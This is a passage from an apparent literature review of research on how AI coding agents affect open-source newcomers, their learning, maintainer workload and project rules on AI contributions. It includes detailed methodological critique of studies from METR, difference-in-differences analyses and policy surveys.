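The most optimistic evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub users for 28 months and compared early adopters of Claude Code with later ones, dating adoption by the first commit that named it as co-author. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a person worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, and the number of languages new to them rose by 1.2, about four times the usual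 rate. People who had previously worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists.

Quispe and Xu say that they measure "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". A Python programmer who ships a program in Rust with an agent's help has not necessarily learned any Rust. When Quispe and Xu left out every commit that named Claude as co-author, about two thirds of the rise in languages remained. This might suggest some learning if the remaining commits were people's unassisted work, as they assume, but that assumption seems too generous. Some users hide the signature, and Khosravani and Mockus found that any single kind of trace misses much of what agents write.

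The timing is also a problem because somebody who decides to build something in Rust may install an agent for that project, so the project might have caused the adoption rather than the reverse. Quispe and Xu acknowledge this and call their estimates associations. Commits also rose at adoption, and people who program more will use more languages.

Even as a measure of output, the finding matters for recruitment. People who use a library written in a language they don't know can now fix a bug in it, which adds to the pool of possible newcomers. But they can't easily review other people's patches in that language, which maintainers have to do. In Quispe and Xu's model, developers get value from an agent's work only if they can specify and check it.

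In practice, some developers check agents' work less than others. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) covers 9,427 agent-written pull requests from before August 2025. Developers with less experience in a project were more likely than its core developers to merge such changes without running the automatic checks. On average, people accepted 74.1% of the pull requests without modifying them. Some will have read the code carefully and found nothing to change, but we would also expect this result if many people were working like the low scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

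### Whether agents save maintainers time

If newcomers learn less from writing patches, maintainers could make up for it with more teaching, provided that agents give them the time. The best-known measurement of AI's effect on developers' speed is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, studied 16 developers on mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have far surpassed.

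*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, which began in August 2025. AI now cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for 47 new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, but both estimates of the time saved are probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

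Newer figures are larger but don't come from comparisons with unaided work. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects these answers are too high, since developers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, to work on the same problem for eight hours. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This shows how fast the tools are improving, but not how much time either model saves over working without AI.

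Agents therefore probably save experienced developers time on their own coding tasks. METR's trials did not measure time spent reviewing strangers' patches, sorting issues or answering questions, which is the work an AI co-maintainer is meant to reduce. Developers may also not spend the time they save on newcomers. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) cite organisers of community events who say that unverified AI contributions have shifted maintainers' time from mentoring to reviewing. They note that systematic evidence on how future maintainers are trained remains limited.

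### From an hour's task to a maintainer

The longest of these learning tasks took under an hour, and people worked alone on code that nobody would ever use. A maintainer needs to know how the code works, but also why it works that way, which odd behaviour other programs depend on, and which past attempts failed. Newcomers learn this over years, by having changes turned down, arguing about designs and handling complaints when something they merged breaks. Fred, the Python newcomer from the first section, for example, had to defend his module in public. None of these experiments tests whether people still learn such things when an agent writes the module.

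The losses could shrink or grow over time. A developer who works on the same part of a project for a year will see the same code repeatedly and may learn what she missed the first time. But if she gives every later task to an agent too, she may never encounter the errors that would have taught her. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) has longer-run data and finds that newer groups of learners practise in a style consistent with heavy AI use, but it does not establish that AI caused the change.

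Expecting a reviewer's questions might also motivate people to learn in a way the experiments did not. Oertel and colleagues cite work in which people who handed part of a memory task to a tool did worse on a surprise test, but hardly worse if they knew the test was coming. A contributor who expects a maintainer to question her patch is like the people who knew. But Shen and Tamkin's participants knew about the quiz and still learned less with AI, perhaps because the instructions stressed speed and their pay did not depend on their scores.

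The experiments also lacked a group that learned from another person, as Shen and Tamkin point out about their own. An AI co-maintainer's replies will partly replace a maintainer's, so the most important comparison for projects is between newcomers whose patches an agent reviews and newcomers whose patches a person reviews.

### An adequate test

Such a test would follow newcomers in real projects for at least a year, preferably longer. It would randomly assign whether the project's agent writes patches for newcomers or only explains the code, and whether the agent reviews their pull requests alone or with a maintainer. Mentoring programmes such as Google Summer of Code would be a practical place to start, because they already bring in newcomers in groups.

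Researchers could not rely on participants to obey a ban on AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and METR lost participants who refused to work without it. A better design would assign each person a tool, let them work as they like, and compare people by the tool they were assigned. This would make differences between the tools look smaller. For example, if 30% of the newcomers assigned the explaining agent used another tool to write their patches and gained nothing from the explanations, a true difference of 15 points on a test would appear as about 10.5.

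The tests should cover what maintainers do. Newcomers could look for a bug planted in a part of the project they have worked on, once without AI and once with any tool they like, since real maintainers will have agents too. They could also judge a patch that passes every automatic check but conflicts with the project's design. If the effect on these tests were half the size of the one Shen and Tamkin found, detecting it would take about 115 people in each group who stayed long enough to be tested. About 5% of newcomers to conventional projects become core contributors within a year, and a study would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half in that share.

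The analysis would also have to count the people who leave. If the explaining agent annoyed casual contributors so much that they quit, as the ratings in Balepur and colleagues' study suggest some might, the remaining newcomers would be more committed and would probably do well on any test. Testing only them would make the agent seem to improve learning even if it had no effect.

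## Before-and-after comparisons of projects that adopted AI agents

Thousands of projects have already adopted AI agents by choice, so researchers can compare their contributors before and after adoption without running an expensive year-long experiment on newcomers. These comparisons give the most direct evidence so far on whether agents change who takes part. The main results of three such studies from mid-2026 seem to disagree. One reports a fall in newcomers' share of participation, another reports no significant fall in the number of newcomers, and the third reports an increase in active contributors.

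### How difference-in-differences works

Simple before-and-after comparisons can be very misleading. Khosravani and Mockus counted commits in four projects that adopted OpenHands, a coding agent, and found 151 in the months before adoption and 752 in the months after. In one project, monthly activity rose 103-fold right after adoption. The projects had done little beforehand, so some may have started serious work and installed an agent at the same time. Khosravani and Mockus warn against treating their simple before-and-after tables as effect sizes.

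Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in similar projects without an agent. Suppose a group of projects adopts an agent in January and its average number of newcomers per quarter falls from 20 to 18, while the average in similar projects without an agent falls from 16 to 12.

| | Quarter before | Quarter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Non-adopters | 16 | 12 | −4 |
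| Estimated effect of adoption | | | +2 |

The adopters went from 20 newcomers to 18, which on its own suggests that the agent drove newcomers away. But if they had lost four newcomers like the other projects, they would have ended at 16, so the estimated effect of the agent is two extra newcomers. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. They can't observe what would have happened to the adopters without an agent, so they check whether newcomer numbers in the two groups changed by similar amounts in the months before adoption.

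The estimate also depends on whether changes are compared as counts or as proportions. The non-adopters lost a quarter of their newcomers. If the adopters had also lost a quarter, they would have ended with 15, so the estimated effect is three newcomers, or 20%. Several of the studies below use logarithms, which compare proportions in this way.

Projects adopt agents in different months. Older versions of the method sometimes used early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, which distorts the result if the effect of adoption grows or fades over time. Newer versions compare adopters only with projects that have not yet adopted agents or never do.

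In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used such a version to study how agents affect the speed and quality of development. They used each project's age, activity in the previous six months and longer history to estimate its chance of adopting an agent. They then matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that used the same programming language and had a similar estimated chance.

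If you picked one adopter and one non-adopter at random, the adopter would have the higher estimated chance of adopting agents in 92% to 99% of cases. Few non-adopters look like adopters, so good matches are scarce. For the 117 adopters that had already used AI code editors, only 73 comparison projects were left. Even after matching, code complexity was significantly higher in these adopters than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent-written pull request. An agent can't affect a project's code before the project adopts it, so either the adoption dates were wrong or the two groups already differed.

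### Copilot in 2021 and 2022

Most of the newer work builds on *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024), which studied GitHub's Copilot when it only suggested code while a programmer typed. The study had better data on adoption than any of the later ones, because GitHub provided the proportion of each project's contributing developers who used Copilot each month. Song, Agarwal and Wen compared 4,491 projects where people used Copilot with 3,146 where nobody did, from January 2021 to December 2022. For each adopter, they built a weighted mix of non-adopters that had followed the same path before adoption.

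After projects adopted Copilot, the number of people with a merged pull request rose by 3.4%, and the number of merged pull requests by 5.9%. Merging took 8% longer on average, and people wrote 6.5% more comments per merged pull request. Song and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that the increases arose only because growing projects are more likely to adopt Copilot. They predicted each project's use from whether its developers' collaborators on other projects had adopted it, and the results were similar. This supports the optimists' claim that more people contribute when contributing takes less effort, although the gain is small.

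Core developers gained disproportionately. Their share of merged pull requests rose by 5.4 percentage points, or 6.5%, which implies a starting share of about 83%. Song and colleagues report that peripheral developers, who don't have the right to change the code directly, also contributed more in absolute terms, but the arithmetic makes this harder to accept. If a project merges 100 pull requests, 83 of them from core developers, and the total grows to 106 while the core's share grows to 88.4%, then core developers have 94 and everybody else has 12, down from 17.

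Song and colleagues caution that their absolute effects can't be compared in size, because the method builds a different comparison group for each outcome. Averaging shares across projects also gives small projects as much weight as large ones. Their results show that the core gained more than the periphery, but the evidence that the periphery gained at all is weaker than it first appears. Peripheral developers' pull requests also took longer to merge relative to the project's average.

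### Three studies of coding agents

*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026), the largest of the 2026 studies, applied difference-in-differences to 11,097 GitHub projects between January 2023 and May 2026. It found no significant change in the number of human contributors after projects adopted an agent (estimate 0.014, p = 0.224). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.009 to +0.037. If the study measured contributors on a logarithmic scale, as is usual, the true change probably lies between a 1% loss and a 4% gain, which would rule out a large immediate loss of people.

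Newcomers' share of participation did fall right after adoption, by 3.7 percentage points (p < 0.001), and stayed at the lower level. Human contributor density, a measure of people's relative share of participation, fell by 0.019 (p = 0.002). Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents change who takes part rather than displacing people, and that the size of the effect depends on a project's size, language and maturity.

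They also found that review became 5.3% deeper, and take this as a sign that agents move work from writing code to reviewing it. If a measure of review includes comments by bots, a project that installs an AI reviewer that comments often will appear to review more deeply even if its maintainers write less than before. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that comments per merged pull request in vLLM, a program for running language models, rose from 0.87 to 3.63 over several years, but bots wrote some of those comments.

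In *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the fear that agents crowd out newcomers, either by taking the simple tasks that beginners start with or by making the code harder to read. They searched GitHub for projects that had added a configuration file for an agent, such as Cursor or Claude Code, and treated the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. They found 1,888 projects and based the main analysis on the 603 that had a genuine period of activity before adoption, which they matched with non-adopters.

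The number of newcomers did not fall significantly after adoption. Estimates ranged from a small increase to a slight, insignificant dip, depending on the method. Onboarding and retention did not change either. The number of good first issues showed no decline, but few projects use the label consistently enough for a reliable test, and Xu and colleagues could not check whether adopters and non-adopters had been on parallel trends.

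Code became more complex. A score of how hard each function is to follow rose by about 11% in Python, and a count of the separate paths through the code rose by 3% to 4% across all languages. The Python increase is about a quarter of an earlier estimate. Newcomer participation did not decline even in the groups where complexity rose. Either newcomers can cope with somewhat harder code, perhaps with agents of their own, or the increase is too small to put them off. Agarwal and colleagues found a larger rise in whole-project complexity, roughly 39%, so the second explanation may not hold where agents have done more of the work.

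Whether "no significant decline" is reassuring depends on how small a decline the study could have detected. Agarwal and colleagues measured the change in commits for 401 adopters that had no earlier AI tools, with a standard error of about 5%, so a change of less than 10% would not have been significant. A study of 603 adopters with equally noisy data could miss a fall of up to about 8%. It would probably have detected a drop from 200 newcomers a year to 150, as in the earlier illustration of core size, but it might have missed a 5% loss.

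*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies developers' conversations with AI assistants, using a tool that saves them in the project's own files, where anyone can read them. Fang and colleagues collected more than 13,000 of these conversations and kept 1,240 projects for analysis. They used the date of each project's earliest saved conversation as its adoption date. In 632 of the projects, that conversation took place before the project appeared on GitHub or at the same moment, so the before-and-after comparison covers only the other 608.

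The average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7, but the median stayed at 1.0, so most of these projects had one active contributor both before and after adoption. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group and describe their results only as associations. They repeated the analysis on 114 projects that were more mature, averaging 5.0 contributors and 3.5 years of age. Among these, the share of contributors who were active fell from 87.9% to 74.1%, whereas in the full group it rose from 78.9% to 86.8%.

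The different lengths of the two periods could explain both results. Fang and colleagues counted everyone who made at least one commit at any time before adoption, or at any time after it. A young project may have existed for only a few weeks before its first saved conversation, so more people would appear in the longer period afterwards even if the AI had no effect. A mature project had years to collect contributors before adoption and at most 18 months afterwards, so fewer would appear after adoption. The rise from 1.4 to 1.7 is therefore weak evidence that AI attracts contributors.

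Fang and colleagues also surveyed developers. Of the 25 who replied, 80% agreed that AI support makes them more comfortable about making a first contribution. But those 25 were 4% of the developers who received the survey, and all came from projects that publish their AI conversations.

### How a share can fall when nobody leaves

The apparent conflict is mainly between Zhang and colleagues, who found a smaller share of newcomers, and Xu and colleagues, who found no fall in their number. Both can be right if agents add pull requests without displacing newcomers. For example, if a project receives 100 pull requests a month, 15 of them from newcomers, and agents then add another 33, the newcomers' share falls from 15% to about 11% even though they submit as many as before.

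| Pull requests per month | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| From newcomers | 15 | 15 |
| From established contributors | 85 | 85 |
| From agents | 0 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 133 |
| Newcomers' share | 15% | 11.3% |

If activity rises by a third and the number of newcomers stays the same, newcomers' share falls by 3.7 percentage points, the drop that Zhang and colleagues estimated. A rise of that size is plausible. Agarwal and colleagues found that commits rose by 36% on average in projects where agents were the first AI tool, though by only 3% in projects that already used AI editors.

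Whether dilution explains the result depends on the denominator Zhang and colleagues used to calculate newcomers' participation. They write in their abstract that people's relative share declines as AI-generated pull requests accumulate, which suggests that the denominator for human density includes agents' pull requests. They don't specify there whether the denominator for newcomers' share also includes them.

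If the denominator is all pull requests, the table shows what happened, and there is no conflict with Xu and colleagues. If it is only pull requests from human accounts, dilution is still possible, because many people send an agent's work from their own accounts. If established contributors used agents to send 33 more pull requests under their own names, newcomers' share would fall to the same 11.3%.

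The third possibility is that the denominator counts people, in which case extra pull requests from existing contributors could not lower the share. If the total number of contributors stayed the same, a fall from 15% to 11.3% would mean that a project with 100 contributors had about 11 newcomers instead of 15, and about four more established contributors. This real loss of about a quarter of its newcomers would fit the erosion argument and contradict Xu and colleagues.

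Dilution may not explain the whole fall. In the table, agents reduce every human share by a quarter. But if human density means people's share of all activity, and it was close to 100% before agents arrived, a fall of 0.019 is only about two percentage points. That much dilution would have reduced newcomers' share from 15% to about 14.7%. Most of the fall would then have some other cause, such as established contributors sending more work or newcomers sending less. This check isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues may have defined density differently.

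The timing makes dilution more plausible, because newcomers' share fell at once and then stayed level. If agents were using up the beginner tasks, or word were spreading that a project no longer needed people, the share would more likely have kept falling over the months. Comparing the number of first-time contributors per project before and after adoption would settle the question.

### Whether a smaller share can still do harm

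Newcomers could be worse off even if just as many of them contribute, because maintainers have limited time. Suppose the maintainers of the project in the table have 40 hours a month for review. They can spend 24 minutes on each pull request if there are 100, but only 18 if there are 133. If they keep to 24 minutes and review everything in order, they fall behind by 33 pull requests a month. After three months, 99 are waiting, and a newcomer who submits a patch waits about a month for a reply.

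The harm depends on whether agents' pull requests compete with newcomers' for maintainers' attention. They may not compete if a maintainer merges her own agent's work after a quick look, and most agent-written pull requests in popular projects have no recorded human review. Results on older tools suggest some competition. Song and colleagues found that core developers did more reviews after adopting Copilot, but pull requests took longer to merge, especially those from peripheral developers.

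Maintainers could also protect newcomers by reviewing their patches first. A project may treat newcomers well or ignore them whatever their share of all pull requests, so the time until a person replies to a newcomer is a better warning sign than that share.

The best evidence against this kind of harm is Xu and colleagues' finding that retention did not change. If newcomers had been getting much less attention, and attention affects whether they return, retention should have fallen. But that finding is an average across projects that adopted agents, and in many of them agents may have done very little.

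### What counts as adoption

Researchers have dated adoption by usage records, configuration files, saved conversations and the first agent-written pull request. Each method picks out different projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) re-examined 509 projects that had agent-written pull requests and found that 236 (46%) had no AI configuration file. A study that relied on configuration files, as Xu and colleagues' did, would miss those projects and could even treat some of them as non-adopters.

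Hidden adopters in the comparison group make effects look smaller. Robbes and colleagues very roughly estimated that about 19% of all projects use agents but have no agent files. If 19% of a comparison group used agents, starting at the same time as the adopters and with the same consequences, a true 10% loss of newcomers would appear as a loss of about 8%. The proportion in a real comparison group may be higher, since matching selects apparent non-adopters that resemble adopters.

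Many projects counted as adopters hardly use agents. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) covers 25,264 agent-written pull requests in 2,361 projects and finds intensive use concentrated in a relatively small group. The median project had one or two such pull requests in three months, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). A newcomer there would probably never notice the agent. An average effect close to zero could therefore hide serious losses in some projects. If a tenth of adopters lost 30% of their newcomers and the rest lost none, the average loss would be 3%, which none of these studies could easily detect.

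Adoption may not last. In the projects Fang and colleagues studied, commits that included saved AI conversations fell from 32.8% of all commits in the first month after adoption to 4.4% by the twelfth, though some developers may have kept using agents and only stopped saving their conversations. Difference-in-differences analyses usually treat adoption as permanent, so a project that tried an agent for a month and gave up would still count as an adopter a year later.

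Selection remains a problem even with accurate dates. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of 806 projects that adopted the Cursor editor, notes that adopters may already be more active than other projects. A maintainer who installs an agent may have new plans for the project that would attract newcomers anyway, which would make agents look better for newcomers than they are. Or the maintainer may be short of help because newcomers have already stopped coming, which would make agents look worse than they are. Matching projects on past activity removes these differences only if they have already affected the project's record.

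### New projects, and changes that affect every project

Before-and-after comparisons require data from before a project adopted an agent. Xu and colleagues left 1,285 of their 1,888 adopters out of the main analysis because they lacked a genuine period before adoption, and Fang and colleagues left out about half of their projects for a similar reason. Their results are therefore weak evidence about projects that used an agent from the first day, and most new projects now use agents. Researchers could instead count how many outsiders had contributed to these projects by a given age, and compare that with projects that started a few years earlier. They would need to account for other changes on GitHub since then.

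The method also removes any effect that AI has on adopters and non-adopters alike. In the example at the start of this section, the non-adopters lost four newcomers a quarter. If AI caused that loss, for instance because users now ask an assistant for help instead of visiting projects' pages, as Koren and colleagues argue, it affected the adopters too. The method would cancel out this shared loss and show a gain of two newcomers. Projects that have never adopted an agent also receive pull requests that strangers wrote with agents, and *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* reports a rise in one-time contributors' submissions that maintainers are much less likely to merge. Studies of adoption by individual projects can show whether using agents puts a project at a disadvantage, but not whether agents are shrinking the supply of newcomers to open source as a whole.

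The follow-up periods are also short. Agarwal and colleagues measured effects for six months, and most of their adopters had started in the spring and summer of 2025. Even Zhang and colleagues, whose data end in May 2026, could have followed such projects for only about a year. A year is long enough to see whether newcomers stop arriving, but too short to see a change in the number of maintainers, which responds to recruitment over many years.

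### An agent that reviews

The studies above define adoption by tools that mainly write code. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* comes closest to testing an AI co-maintainer, because it examines what happened when Copilot began reviewing pull requests in 2025. It covers 3,937 projects written mainly in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. The study follows 689 maintainers from the month Copilot first appeared in their reviews and compares them with 1,902 who never worked with it. Humans still made the final decision to merge.

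Copilot did not reduce the maintainers' workload. Maintainers who worked with it handled about 10% more pull requests, each with about 14% more review comments, so they had roughly a quarter more comments to deal with. Some of the extra comments may have been Copilot's own. Pull requests from people rose by about 8% on average and those from bots by about 5%. Most of the 119 bot accounts were rule-based, and only 13 belonged to language-model agents.

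Pull requests from people were merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them. At any given moment, an open pull request from a person was 4.2% more likely to be merged if it had a Copilot review, while one from a bot was 21.5% less likely. People's pull requests also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer changed files, so some of the growth in their number may come from contributors splitting the same work into more pull requests.

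The 8% rise is an average over time. People's pull requests jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group. The study suggests that contributors put more of their work through bots and that AI reviews may discourage them from taking part directly. If so, an agent that does maintainers' work could shrink the contributor base even where agents that write code do not.

The way the study dates adoption could produce part of this pattern. A maintainer who handles fifty pull requests in a month is more likely to come across Copilot for the first time than one who handles two, so recorded adoption dates will tend to fall in busy months. The study excludes each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request but keeps the rest of that month's activity. Activity would then return to normal even if Copilot had no effect. This timing doesn't easily explain why activity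 fell below the comparison group's, unless maintainers tend to turn on an AI reviewer when their projects are at a peak. Mature projects in Fang and colleagues' data similarly show a short burst of commits after adoption, then a decline.

The study groups all human pull requests together, so a maintainer's tenth patch of the month counts the same as a newcomer's first. Its records cover almost a million pull requests, enough to separate newcomers from regulars. Researchers could use them to compare how often newcomers returned if they arrived just before or just after a project turned on the Copilot reviewer. That comparison would be less distorted by maintainers' choice of whom to answer than a comparison of newcomers who heard only from Copilot with those who also heard from a person.

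## First contributions since 2023 and the limits projects have put on them

Comparing adopters with non-adopters can't reveal a change that reached every project at once, so researchers also compare projects with their own past. These comparisons suggest that newcomers have fared worse than the adoption studies indicated, although it is unclear how much of the change AI caused. Projects have also written rules about AI contributions, and a few no longer accept patches from strangers.

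### How 2025 compared with a forecast

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* covers 294 popular projects listed in a directory of projects that offer tasks to newcomers. The researchers collected 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues from January 2023 to December 2025, excluded accounts whose names marked them as bots, and combined the projects' activity by week. They had no group of projects unaffected by AI for comparison, so they fitted a statistical model to the usual level and weekly variation of each measure in 2023 and 2024 and used it to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. They treat the gap between the forecast and the real figures as the likely effect of AI.

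Pull requests ran 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week across the 294 projects. The merge rate for all pull requests was only about 1% below it. The large change was among one-time contributors, which here means people who sent exactly one pull request or issue to a project. They sent 5.8% more pull requests than the forecast, but their merge rate was 18.2% lower, a fall of about nine percentage points. The published effects imply roughly these weekly totals for all the projects together:

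| One-time contributors, per week | Forecast for 2025 | Actual 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests sent | 422 | 447 |
| Merge rate | 50% | 41% |
| Pull requests merged | 209 | 181 |

Projects therefore merged about 13% fewer patches from one-time contributors than forecast, although they received more. For the average project, this is one fewer merged patch every ten weeks.

The researchers chose the start of 2025 as the dividing line because complaints about AI contributions became common that year on Reddit, in blogs and on a mailing list for open source mentors. People adopted AI gradually, so any single date is somewhat arbitrary. Some were already submitting AI-written patches in 2023 and 2024, which would make 2025 look less unusual than it was. But the measured difference between the two periods would also include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, such as growth in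 the number of GitHub users.

The researchers ran a placebo test that treated January 2024 as the date of the change. Nothing special happened then, so a sound method should find little or no effect. They found no effect on pull requests but significant effects on issues, which suggests that issues were already changing before 2025. The study's other results, that people filed 8.1% fewer issues than forecast and that projects completed a smaller share of them, therefore provide little evidence about AI. The researchers report placebo tests only for the overall totals, not for the 18.2% fall among one-time contributors.

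The separate forecasts are also inconsistent with one another. Everyone in the data is either a one-time or a recurring contributor, yet the merge rate fell by about 1% overall, by 3.5% among recurring contributors and by 18.2% among one-time contributors. The overall rate should not fall by less than the rate in both groups unless the mix of pull requests changes, and the mix barely changed, because both groups sent about 6% to 7% more. The forecasts probably have errors of a few percentage points, which is too small to explain a fall of nine points.

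The definition of the group is a bigger worry, because it depends on what people did after their first pull request. If more newcomers with merged patches had opened a second pull request, they would have left the group, and its merge rate would have fallen even if projects treated newcomers exactly as before. A better measure would include every newcomer's first pull request.

### Fewer beginner tasks and fewer merges

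In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026), Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues used that better measure, but only for patches that address a good first issue. They followed 37 of the most popular software projects on GitHub from July 2021 to June 2025. Thirty of these used the "good first issue" label.

| Year to June | Issues with the label | Labelled issues that a newcomer took up | Newcomers' merge rate on them |
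|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.92% | 25.1% | about 60% |
| 2023 | 0.87% | 28.9% | 61.9% |
| 2024 | 0.88% | 27.1% | 48.5% |
| 2025 | 0.57% | 27.7% | 42.2% |

A test for the most likely turning point placed the drop in labels at January 2024. The label appeared on 0.91% of issues before then and 0.63% afterwards. Seven of the 30 projects showed a falling trend, two a rising one, and 21 no significant trend. The overall decline remained significant without the five projects where the share fell most.

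The reasons seem to differ between projects. The video downloader yt-dlp added protections against spam in August 2024 and then used the label much less. The game engine Godot did not use the label for 17 months, and during that time it rewrote its contribution guidelines to deter spam. Next.js, a tool for building websites, made no visible change to its documents. Hoshikawa and colleagues suspect that low-quality AI contributions made the label less attractive to maintainers, but they call the evidence anecdotal.

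The timing of the fall in the merge rate fits chat assistants better than coding agents. About two thirds of the fall had happened by the year to June 2024, before agents that open their own pull requests came into wide use. People could already paste a chatbot's answer into a patch, and newcomers' pull request descriptions became much longer from January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Neither the length of the description nor the size of the change predicted which patches projects merged.

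Changes in the kinds of tasks newcomers chose explain almost none of the fall in their merge rate. The rate for bug fixes dropped from 83.5% in the year to June 2023 to 45.9% two years later, while the rate for new features stayed at about 54%.

Competition for tasks may explain some of the latest fall. If the total number of issues was the same each year, projects labelled over a third fewer good first issues in the last year than in the first, yet newcomers sent about as many pull requests for them. The number of pull requests for each labelled issue that newcomers took up would then have risen from about 1.1 to about 1.6. A project normally merges only one fix per issue, so the others fail however good they are. The steady 27% in the table therefore means that newcomers stayed interested while competing for fewer tasks. Mentors on the mailing list similarly described contributors "gobbling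 up" issues and monopolising the simplest ones.

### What projects have written down

Most of the popular projects on GitHub still have no written rules on AI. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active projects there and found AI rules for contributors in 245 of them, or 12%. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281.

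Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Two thirds require a person to take steps such as understanding, reviewing or testing the change, and 48.8% require disclosure of AI use. Many projects that accept AI-written code want people to write their own messages. Of all the policies, 27.8% ban AI from discussions and review comments, and only 13.9% permit it there.

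The share of bans is similar on a separate tracker, Open Source Says No. On 20 November 2026 it listed 221 policies of large or widely used projects, 24 of which ban AI-generated contributions (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*).

Few of the policies aim directly at newcomers. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions. Of these, 91 involve closing pull requests with little or no review, 39 ban users, and 26 bar agents that work without supervision. Only nine restrict new or outside contributors specifically, and three stop pull requests altogether. For example, the maintainers of Mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors, close pull requests from new contributors that are mostly AI-generated with little human input.

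Even a neutral rule can affect newcomers more than regular contributors. A maintainer who closes anything that looks like careless AI output must judge by appearances, and she knows less about newcomers. She may ask a regular contributor about a clumsy patch but close a similar one from a newcomer. None of the policy studies measures how often projects wrongly close pull requests that newcomers wrote themselves.

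Maintainers are still rewriting these rules. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half. The revisions often tighten quality controls or disclosure rules, but at least one project replaced a ban with guidance for coding agents.

### Why projects ban AI, and whom they exempt

Robles and German looked at the reasons behind the rules. Their 209 projects include a hand-collected list with many bans, so the 42 projects that prohibit AI contributions don't show how common bans are. The reasons they give are still informative:

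| Reason | Share of the 42 projects |
|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 81% |
| Quality and correctness of the code | 79% |
| Copyright and licensing | 57% |
| Contributors' learning and development | about a third |
| Ethical objections, such as energy use and treatment of workers | 19% |

Most of these projects therefore want to protect reviewers' time, and only a minority mention the supply of future contributors. Their reasons affect how long the bans will last. Better models would weaken the objection about quality and might weaken the one about workload, but they would not address the worry that contributors don't learn. Zig, which bets on future contributors, has developed that worry most fully, and its objection would apply even to a perfect AI-written patch.

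Seventeen of the 209 projects (8%) explicitly distinguish new contributors from regular ones. Five of them, including the terminal program Ghostty and the data library Polars, let maintainers exempt trusted people from the AI rules. Six, including the JavaScript code checker ESLint, limit contributions to issues that the project has already accepted or discussed. Three, including the main Python project, apply stricter rules to participants in mentoring programmes.

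Another six projects reserve good first issues for human newcomers, including Firefox and LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers. According to LLVM's rule, these tasks are seldom urgent and are "intended to be learning opportunities for new contributors". The rule bars everyone from using AI tools on them, so it would also apply to a maintainer's own agent. It is one of the few written protections against an AI co-maintainer doing the easy work before newcomers can.

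Reserving tasks only helps if projects keep labelling them, and they now label fewer. The rule also depends on honesty, because a newcomer who deletes an agent's signature and submits its fix under her own name looks the same as one who spent a weekend learning the code. Exempting trusted people seems sensible given the learning experiments, since maintainers already know the project and newcomers don't. But it also means the limits don't apply to the people who set them.

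### curl, ESLint and Matplotlib

The network transfer tool curl paid people who reported security flaws from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. According to Chiang, the programme confirmed 87 flaws and paid out more than $100,000. In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports were real, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were. Curl's author blamed a flood of AI-written reports and ended the payments to remove the incentive to invent flaws. People can still report flaws without payment.

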